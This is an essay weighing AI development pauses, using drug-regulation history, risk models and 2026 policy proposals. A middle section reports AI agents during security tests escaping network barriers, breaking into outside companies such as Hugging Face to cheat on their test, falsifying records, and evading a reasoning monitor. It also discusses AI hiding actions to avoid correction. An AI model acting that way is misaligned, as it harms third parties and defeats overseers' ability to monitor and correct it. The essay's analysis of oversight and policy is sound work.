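A civilisation can correct an error of caution, but too late to help the people who died waiting. The same is true of errors of haste that the civilisation survives. Withdrawing a harmful drug, for example, doesn't heal the patients it has already injured. In both cases, correction mostly protects other people from the same mistake.

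### Deaths that nobody sees

Drug regulators get clearer signals about errors of haste than about errors of caution. Suppose ten new drugs are ready for sale. Nine would each save 1,000 lives a year, and the tenth would kill 2,000 people before doctors noticed and stopped prescribing it. Two more years of tests would identify the bad drug, but the delay to the good ones would cost

9 × 1,000 × 2 = 18,000 lives.

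If the regulator approves all ten drugs now, journalists can interview the families of the 2,000 victims. If it waits, nobody can say which patients the other nine drugs would have saved. So a regulator that responds to public anger will tend to wait too long, even if everyone at the agency is trying to save lives.

The American drug law of 1962 followed a very visible disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies. Few of them were born in the United States, where the reviewer Frances Kelsey had held up the drug's approval. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the new law made them also prove that it worked.

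In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the law's costs and benefits. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a compound that nobody had sold before. Companies had introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a favourable profile in a libertarian magazine, lists his main conclusions about the law and the way officials enforced it:

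- they halved the number of new drugs introduced each year, without reducing how often new drugs proved ineffective;
- they doubled the cost of developing a drug;
- they cost consumers an extra $50 million a year by reducing competition;
- they imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

Other economists soon debated the study, starting with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. A basic difficulty is that drug research might have slowed even without the law, for instance because companies had already made the easier discoveries. Economists later compared American companies with British ones, which the law did not govern in their home market. Research had become less productive in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States, which suggests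 the law caused only part of it.

People also disagreed about how to measure a drug's value. An early summary in Reason predicted that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, would reject the assumption that consumers can judge whether a drug works. If consumers can't, their spending is poor evidence of what they lost when fewer new drugs appeared. The dollar figures are therefore less reliable than the general point that delay can do serious harm unnoticed.

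The harm from delay is sometimes obvious. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study that includes the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, estimates that the acceleration had unprecedented net benefits. Governments were publishing daily death counts, and companies already had vaccines in trials, so everyone could see what people were waiting for.

The benefits of caution can be just as hard to see. Americans learned that Kelsey had been right to delay thalidomide, and how many children the delay had protected, only because other countries had sold the drug.

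A worldwide AI pause would make this kind of comparison impossible. If it delayed a cure for a common cancer, no patients abroad would be recovering, and nobody would know what the missing drug was. Nobody would see a catastrophe that the pause prevented, either. Even if people later built a safe superintelligence, they might not know whether the pause had been a mistake, because safety research done during the pause could be the reason the system was safe.

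An error of haste that killed everyone would also give no useful signal. The lesson from drug regulation, that people notice errors of haste more readily, applies only if someone survives to notice them. It is a good reason to expect too much caution about a faulty medical chatbot, but a weaker one for superintelligence, whose worst failure nobody has ever seen.

### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people become safer mainly by taking risks and learning from the results. He opposed "trial without error", his term for forbidding a technology until somebody has solved the problems it might create. In *Searching for Safety*, he instead recommends resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape.

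He had two main reasons, according to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political thinkers. Most improvements in medicine and product design came from trial and error, so a rule that requires today's safest practice may stop anyone from finding a safer one. He also warned, as Sunstein later did, that people may replace a banned chemical with a more dangerous one.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station fits Wildavsky's theory fairly well, although it seemed to count against him. Part of the reactor's core melted, but no one died at the scene, and power companies went on to improve operator training. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that accidents show that risk is part of life.

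One objection is that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Wildavsky partly accepted this, granting in the book that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation in which the slightest error might spread and cause a catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate the dangers they could not recover from, instead of reacting to events.

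AI researchers disagree about how much they can learn from survivable errors. Yudkowsky accepts that experiments on weaker AI are informative, but doubts people will learn enough from them. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems that can't kill everyone, and must then apply the results to one that can. He compares this to testing whether you can trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which a clever thief would repay.

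Others expect the lessons to carry over better. In passages that one of Yudkowsky's readers collected, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from it. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that conditions can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

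Neither analogy shows how well lessons about AI will carry over to other settings. The machine can't detect which country it is in, but an AI might recognise a test and behave better during it. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether an AI behaves differently when it seems to think nobody is watching. The more such checks reveal, the stronger Wildavsky's case becomes for continuing to build and study AI if people could survive losing control of it. That case would still not justify a trial that might kill everyone.

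### The break-ins of 2026

Several AI models broke into outside companies' computers during security tests in 2026. People survived, found out and acted, so all three conditions for correction held, although the signals that something was wrong came late.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got round the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They first reached the internet in late May. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but its warning did not reach the staff who handled a related security problem in early July. Those staff rebuilt the affected system without yet understanding what the agents had been doing. The rebuild happened to delete the agents' message board, but the agents had made another by 8 July.

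The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to help them cheat on their test. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the agents first got online. OpenAI then began stopping the tests and locked away the model that was mainly responsible.

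OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company now requires such monitoring for similar tests. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

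Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI's public disclosure. It found three break-ins by Claude models, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Two of the three victims had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs.

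In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic's understanding of the cases also changed. In July it mainly blamed a technical mistake that had left the models connected to the internet when they had been told they were not. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was also at fault, because they had dismissed evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. If Anthropic had stopped investigating in July, it would have fixed the connection but overlooked how the models behaved.

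These incidents support Wildavsky, since both companies learned things from them that they had not learned from earlier tests. Newer models also show signs of progress. In a simulation of the worst Anthropic case, two of them took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But that rate is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

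These cases are weaker evidence that people could correct a more capable AI. The companies could stop these models because they ran the tests and controlled the computers, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done. An AI that wanted to avoid correction might conceal its actions until people could no longer stop it.

Monitoring may also become less reliable. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. In OpenAI's case, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of some records. If weeks can pass before people notice what today's models are doing, people can't count on noticing in time when an AI has good reasons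 to hide what it is doing.

Companies may also become less willing to act. OpenAI accepted expensive delays after a break-in that embarrassed it publicly, but a company might be more reluctant to stop over an ambiguous warning that only its own staff had seen.

### Are people attached to the present pace?

Status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are, may also keep people from correcting an error they have got used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. When researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6% chose what the other group had.

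Bostrom and Ord's reversal test checks for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse, they should consider whether decreasing it would too. If so, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best. Without a good explanation, they should suspect that they simply prefer what they are used to.

The test was designed for debates about enhancing human intelligence, but it also applies to the pace of AI development. Suppose a minister thinks faster development would be too dangerous and slower development would lead to too many deaths. The minister has to explain why today's pace is about right. That pace results largely from competition between companies, the supply of chips and the mood of investors, not from anyone weighing the danger to the public against the lives that AI might save.

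People who want a pause and people who want to speed up both pass the test, because neither group thinks the current pace is best. Each side can still accuse the other of status quo bias. A supporter of caution may be too attached to a world without superintelligence, and an opponent may be too attached to a world in which companies build more powerful AI every few months.

Bostrom and Ord allow several defences of the status quo, including that the burden of making a change would outweigh its benefits and that the change might turn out very badly. They add that uncertainty alone is not enough, because a change might also turn out much better than anyone expected. Irreversibility can strengthen the argument from risk, but it then supports going slower than today rather than staying at today's pace. The minister would have to show that slowing down further would do more harm than the extra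 safety was worth.

They also propose a double reversal test. Suppose a discovery is about to double the pace of AI development, and governments could pass a rule to keep the pace at today's level. Someone who thinks today's pace is best should welcome the rule. Now suppose the discovery's effect wears off some years later, so that keeping the rule would make development slower than it is today. If that person would still keep the rule, they have a reason to want slower development now.

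The test can equally favour speed. Suppose a chip shortage is about to halve the pace of AI development, and governments could make up for it by funding more research. Anyone who would continue that funding after the shortage ends has a reason to want faster development today.

Both tests work best for small changes to something that people can adjust by degrees, such as how much computing power companies may use. Bostrom and Ord note that the simple test gives a less definite answer for very large changes. Launching a superintelligence would be a very large and perhaps permanent change, so someone can reasonably oppose it without also wanting today's AI to be less capable.

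## Which policies keep both choices open, and what do they cost?

Governments can prepare the means of slowing AI development now and decide later whether to use them, so they don't have to choose today between stopping development and letting it run. Several proposals from 2026 take this approach, and some try to limit both the danger from AI and the delay in developing it.

### Building the brakes first

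In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They warned that AI might become able to design its own successors with little human help. According to Quartz (2026), they proposed a mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow down or pause together. Clark and Favaro thought it would be "good for the world to have the option", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. EM360Tech reports that they also wanted participants to be able to verify any slowdown.

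Some readers doubted Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days before calling for a pause. Such doubts are a good reason to insist on verification, because a pause that outsiders can check depends less on anyone's good intentions.

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July 2026 statement, made a similar request and called for the US government to support an international effort. Its signers argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The blogger thezvi reports a rough count in which the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, though they included many senior researchers.

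Nate Soares, who wants a ban, thought the statement was too mild. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2–20% or 90%. The statement also doesn't specify what would justify using the tools for slowing or stopping AI development, so people who agree to build them may still disagree about when to use them.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow emergency shutdowns of AI systems that could later be reversed. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if an AI resisted a shutdown, hid its actions from monitors, pursued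 a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally killed at least ten people. A company that received such an order would have to preserve the model's weights, so it could restart the model if the shutdown proved to be a mistake.

The "AI Kill Switch" bill doesn't mention pausing the training of new models. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill would have covered that break-in. One of the bill's two sponsors still cites such break-ins as a reason to pass it quickly (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

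The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants a government testing centre to agree with AI companies on what would trigger its plan to move staff and computing away from dangerous research. The agreed guidelines would include "if-then" commitments that take effect when AI reaches a certain level of capability or risk. IFP does not think today's AI justifies using the plan, but it recommends preparations that would be useful even if the feared risks never appear, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. It wants the testing centre to have at least $84 million a year, far less than a pause would cost.

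### Four ways to slow down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project listed four ways the US government could slow down the country's AI companies. Its researchers would start with the simplest and move towards those that need more preparation.

The simplest policy is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies would keep their revenue but could not train better models. They might still prepare training data in advance, and their engineers could keep finding more efficient methods.

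A milder rule would set minimum shares of computing, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving AI. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from ordinary AI research, since most projects involve both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety share. A company that used that share to build better models would be giving its discoveries to its competitors.

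Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only once at least nine months have passed since it finished training. This would matter most if AI were improving very fast, so people who doubt that it will should have less reason to object. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Jeremy Howard suggested a cruder version in which the company with the best model would have to stop using it for AI research, while everyone else could still use it for that purpose. Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still, but a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. Howard doesn't favour slowing down, and was criticising Anthropic for keeping its best model for its own research.

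The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk. Independent assessors, with as much access as employees, would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would forbid companies to exceed a set limit. A company could move faster if it could argue convincingly that doing so was safe. It would also have a reason to choose safer designs, such as AI whose reasoning people can read, even if they cost more.

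The group illustrates the cap with its 18-month scenario, whose figures it offers only "for the sake of example". If regulation lowered the takeover risk from 75% to about 40%, each of three leading companies would run an average risk of about 1% a month.

These numbers roughly fit together. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

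1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

But if the same monthly cap applied for 30 months, the total risk could reach 60%. The cap therefore allows more total risk the longer development takes, unless officials tighten it. The AI Futures Project itself calls 1% a month enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

The figure is so high partly because a country that slows down alone can gain only about a year. The international agreement in the group's *AI 2040: Plan A* might give countries time to set up a reliable system for assessing risk. The plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to stop anyone from racing ahead with idle chips if the agreement collapsed.

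### Can a government limit both danger and delay?

A cap on risk limits the danger, but if safety research went badly, companies might have to wait for decades to stay below the cap. A pause of fixed length limits the delay, but AI might still be very dangerous when the pause ended.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when a government could promise to limit both the risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. The ceiling is a maximum chance of catastrophe in any month. The deadline requires every advance in AI to arrive no more than a year later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

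Whether a government can keep both promises depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan infers a figure from the AI Futures Project's example numbers. He assumes that the fall in risk from 75% to about 40% comes from a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues to use its usual 5% of computing. Each month of research would then have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. Below, a productivity of 1 means research this effective, and 0.5 means research that produces half as much protective knowledge each month.

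More computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. Using all of a company's chips for safety, instead of 5%, makes progress only 2.74 times as fast. With all chips used this way and a productivity of 1, the danger halves every 2.9 months.

Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the most advanced AI in the scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet it. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if every chip does nothing else. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, a total of 30. If research is less productive, the time needed rises in proportion, and it exceeds 30 months when productivity is below

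17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57.

No policy could then keep both promises, because the necessary knowledge would not exist in time.

A productivity of 0.57 would not be enough in practice, since this calculation leaves no chips for developing AI. Gan's plan, which he calls "learn-then-replay", starts with a year of safety research alone. He assumes that the company's supply of computing doubles every six months, so after that year it has four times as much. It can then follow its original AI development schedule exactly a year late, using an eighth of its computing instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

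This plan fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the original scenario. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

Under the plan, customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and would get no services for the first 30 months. The percentage is low only because, in the scenario, AI improves and computing grows so fast that most of the five-year value comes near the end. During those 30 months, a hospital that relied on the company's models would have to manage without them, and the company would earn nothing from them. Gan also leaves out any deaths that the delay might cause. The plan is more useful as evidence that both promises are possible than as a model for legislation.

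If the government could be sure that productivity was at least 1, a plan with a much smaller loss for customers would be enough. The company would spend 7.5 months on safety research alone, then use about 21% of its computing for development, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but still about half of the value over the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would again be about 8%. The plan with the larger loss for customers would reduce it to 2% at the same productivity.

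Good evidence about safety research would therefore be very valuable, because it could show that a government can keep both promises and could cut the five-year cost by about two-thirds. Researchers could start collecting it before any pause.

Gan gets the same productivity requirements when the starting risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, with the ceiling lowered to match. The requirements depend much more on whether lessons from early models apply to later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, learn-then-replay would need a productivity above 1. The plan also depends on chip supplies continuing to grow while nobody is improving AI, which might not happen if investors lost interest.

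### Fixing the danger or fixing the dates

If a government can't promise to keep both the ceiling and the deadline, it has to choose which one it may break. With Gan's ceiling but no deadline, development would take about two years longer than at full speed if productivity was 0.5, and more than four years longer if it was 0.25. If safety research achieved nothing, companies could never build the most advanced AI in the scenario without breaking the ceiling, so the ceiling would become a permanent ban on that AI.

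Under rules that fix how companies use their computing power, the dates of AI development stay the same however well safety research goes, so the risk depends on how well it goes. Gan compares the AI Futures Project's options under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, with each rule calibrated to delay development by about a year.

| Rule | What inspectors must check | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
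|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with the freed computing used for safety research | That nobody is improving models | Falls by 21–68 percentage points |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | What the computing is used for | Falls by 15–71 points |
| Lag on models used for AI research | Which model is doing the research | Between a 12-point rise and a 36-point fall |
| Cap on assessed risk | The risk itself | Between a 24-point rise and a 74-point fall |

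The lag and the cap can raise the risk because they mostly delay the late stages of development, when the models are most dangerous. If researchers learn little during that time, the delay only exposes people to dangerous AI for longer. The pause and the minimum shares are more dependable because they put more computing into safety research early. The cap could produce the best result of these policies, but it is a poor choice for a government that doesn't know whether safety research works.

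### Early pauses and late pauses

In Gan's basic case, a month of delay is worth more at the start than later. Let *m* be the fraction of later danger that a month of research removes, *A* the danger still ahead, and *w* the danger of running the present model for another month. The value of waiting is then

*m* × *A* − *w*.

Gan measures *A* so that the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*A*), which makes a 75% chance equal to 1.386. At the start, with safety research at its usual level, a month's wait is worth

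0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117.

That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. As AI advances, *w* rises because the present model becomes more dangerous, and *A* falls because less danger lies ahead. After about month 16, waiting adds more danger than it removes.

Bostrom prefers a short pause later, between building a superintelligence and deploying it. In Gan's terms, Bostrom assumes *m* is large by then and *w* is zero until deployment. The two models therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how much researchers can learn from weaker AI and how safely they can study stronger AI.

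Gan tests a case that is more favourable to waiting. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what people learn at the start is useless by then, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to about month 9. Pausing at month 9 lowers the risk from 75% to 27%, only slightly better than the 30% from pausing at the start, so in this case having a pause matters far more than when it begins.

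It may also be hard to start a late pause on time. In Gan's scenario, half of the improvement in AI happens in the last three months. If officials planned to pause in month 14 but took two months to recognise that it had come, they would start in month 16, when waiting already did more harm than good. That delay is realistic, as OpenAI took almost eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing in 2026.

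The AI Futures Project would like most of the slowdown to come late, when better AI can help with safety research, but would start it once AI can replace all of a company's software engineers. Its members' median estimates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply before then, but all support a moderate trial slowdown now. A government that plans to wait might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone only after companies had passed more dangerous ones.

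### Red lights and green lights

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports "building the brakes" and using them if safety requires it. He estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whether the risk is measured in existential catastrophes or individual deaths. He thinks safety researchers could easily achieve that reduction each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

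For the same reason, he criticises people who would end a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. Suppose AI still carried a 2% risk of extinction, and another year of research would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would end them, waiting that year would make extinction more likely overall. Yet a 2% risk would fail almost any test that required proof, so the pause would continue.

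Carlsmith argues that a good system needs "green lights" as well as red ones, meaning a way to approve the next step when it is safe enough. He wants the restrictions to apply again at each new level of AI, rather than one long pause followed by a race. Within one country, companies could submit their safety arguments to a regulator and keep their methods secret from competitors, much as aircraft makers do.

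Approval to resume development is harder to arrange between rival countries. Inspectors can't judge whether an American model is safe without learning how it works, and if some of the inspectors are Chinese, the United States will assume that its secrets have leaked. Countries could share their methods, but the leader would give up much of its advantage. They could also agree to stop without a procedure for restarting, which is simpler but makes a permanent ban more likely.

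Carlsmith also doubts that an international pause could last for decades. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability kept halving every eight months as methods improved, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% could in about four and a half. Preventing such research completely would require frightening surveillance of researchers.

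If a pause can last only a few years, people have to use it for work they can finish in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares would use it to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to take more than a decade. He would rather have AI do much of the safety research, but researchers would then need capable models and plenty of computing power, and a complete shutdown would take away their access to both.

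### Powers that officials could misuse

A government with the power to stop dangerous companies can also use it against companies it dislikes. The AI Futures Project admits that a cap on risk is especially easy to abuse in this way, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Minimum shares of computing apply equally to every company, and violations are easier to prove.

The Kill Switch Act has some safeguards. Officials must report each order to Congress, and a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to challenge it in court. The company must obey in the meantime, and if the Secretary doesn't answer its request within five days, the request fails. The bill sets no date on which an order lapses. Congress could improve it by making officials renew each order every month and give fresh reasons, so that a shutdown would end if they did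 nothing.

Refusing to create emergency powers over AI wouldn't prevent abuse, because officials can use laws written for other purposes, as they did when they applied export controls to Anthropic's models. A law written for AI emergencies could be narrower and fairer than what officials improvise during one.

Carlsmith worries more about international enforcement than about national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator needn't own a powerful AI. But no neutral authority exists to enforce a worldwide pause. If one country enforced it with overwhelming military power, or if all development moved into a single project, whoever was in charge might become impossible to remove. He suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. These limits would make a worldwide pause easier to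 end, but also easier to evade.

### Numbers nobody can check

A limit of 1% a month on the risk of AI takeover is useful only if assessors can tell 1% from 5%, and they have no past takeovers to learn from. Suppose one assessor estimates a company's monthly risk at 0.2% and another at 5%. The average is 2.6%, so the company must slow down. If the government had chosen only the first assessor, the company could carry on, so the choice of assessors could matter more than the choice of limit.

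Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project mentions possible definitions ranging from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. The government might lose the power to intervene long before that many people had died.

These problems are a good reason not to make a risk cap the first step. Inspectors can check how much computing a company uses to serve customers much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a takeover. But a company can follow a rule on computing use and still build something dangerous. Assessors could start by publishing their risk estimates without enforcing a limit, to show how far they disagree and whether new evidence brings them closer together.

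### Spending public support too early

Bostrom fears that a premature pause would make people refuse another. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, similarly warns that a badly designed ban might end because its supporters seemed to have "cried wolf", and that the international race could then be more intense than before. Rules that companies could easily evade might also drive careful people out of the industry and leave development to less careful ones.

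OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026 and was still willing to pause again in September, which is mildly reassuring. But both pauses followed actual incidents. People might have less patience with a pause based on a forecast, especially if it interrupted services they used.

The AI Futures Project's main suggestion for a trial would use up less support. The government would require companies to use 5% to 20% of their computing for safety research and publish the results. In Gan's model, taking that share from the computing that serves customers causes no delay, because companies keep developing new AI models at full speed. Customers would lose some services, and the rule would not stop a company about to build something dangerous. But regulators would get practice at inspecting companies, and the results might help show how productive safety research is.
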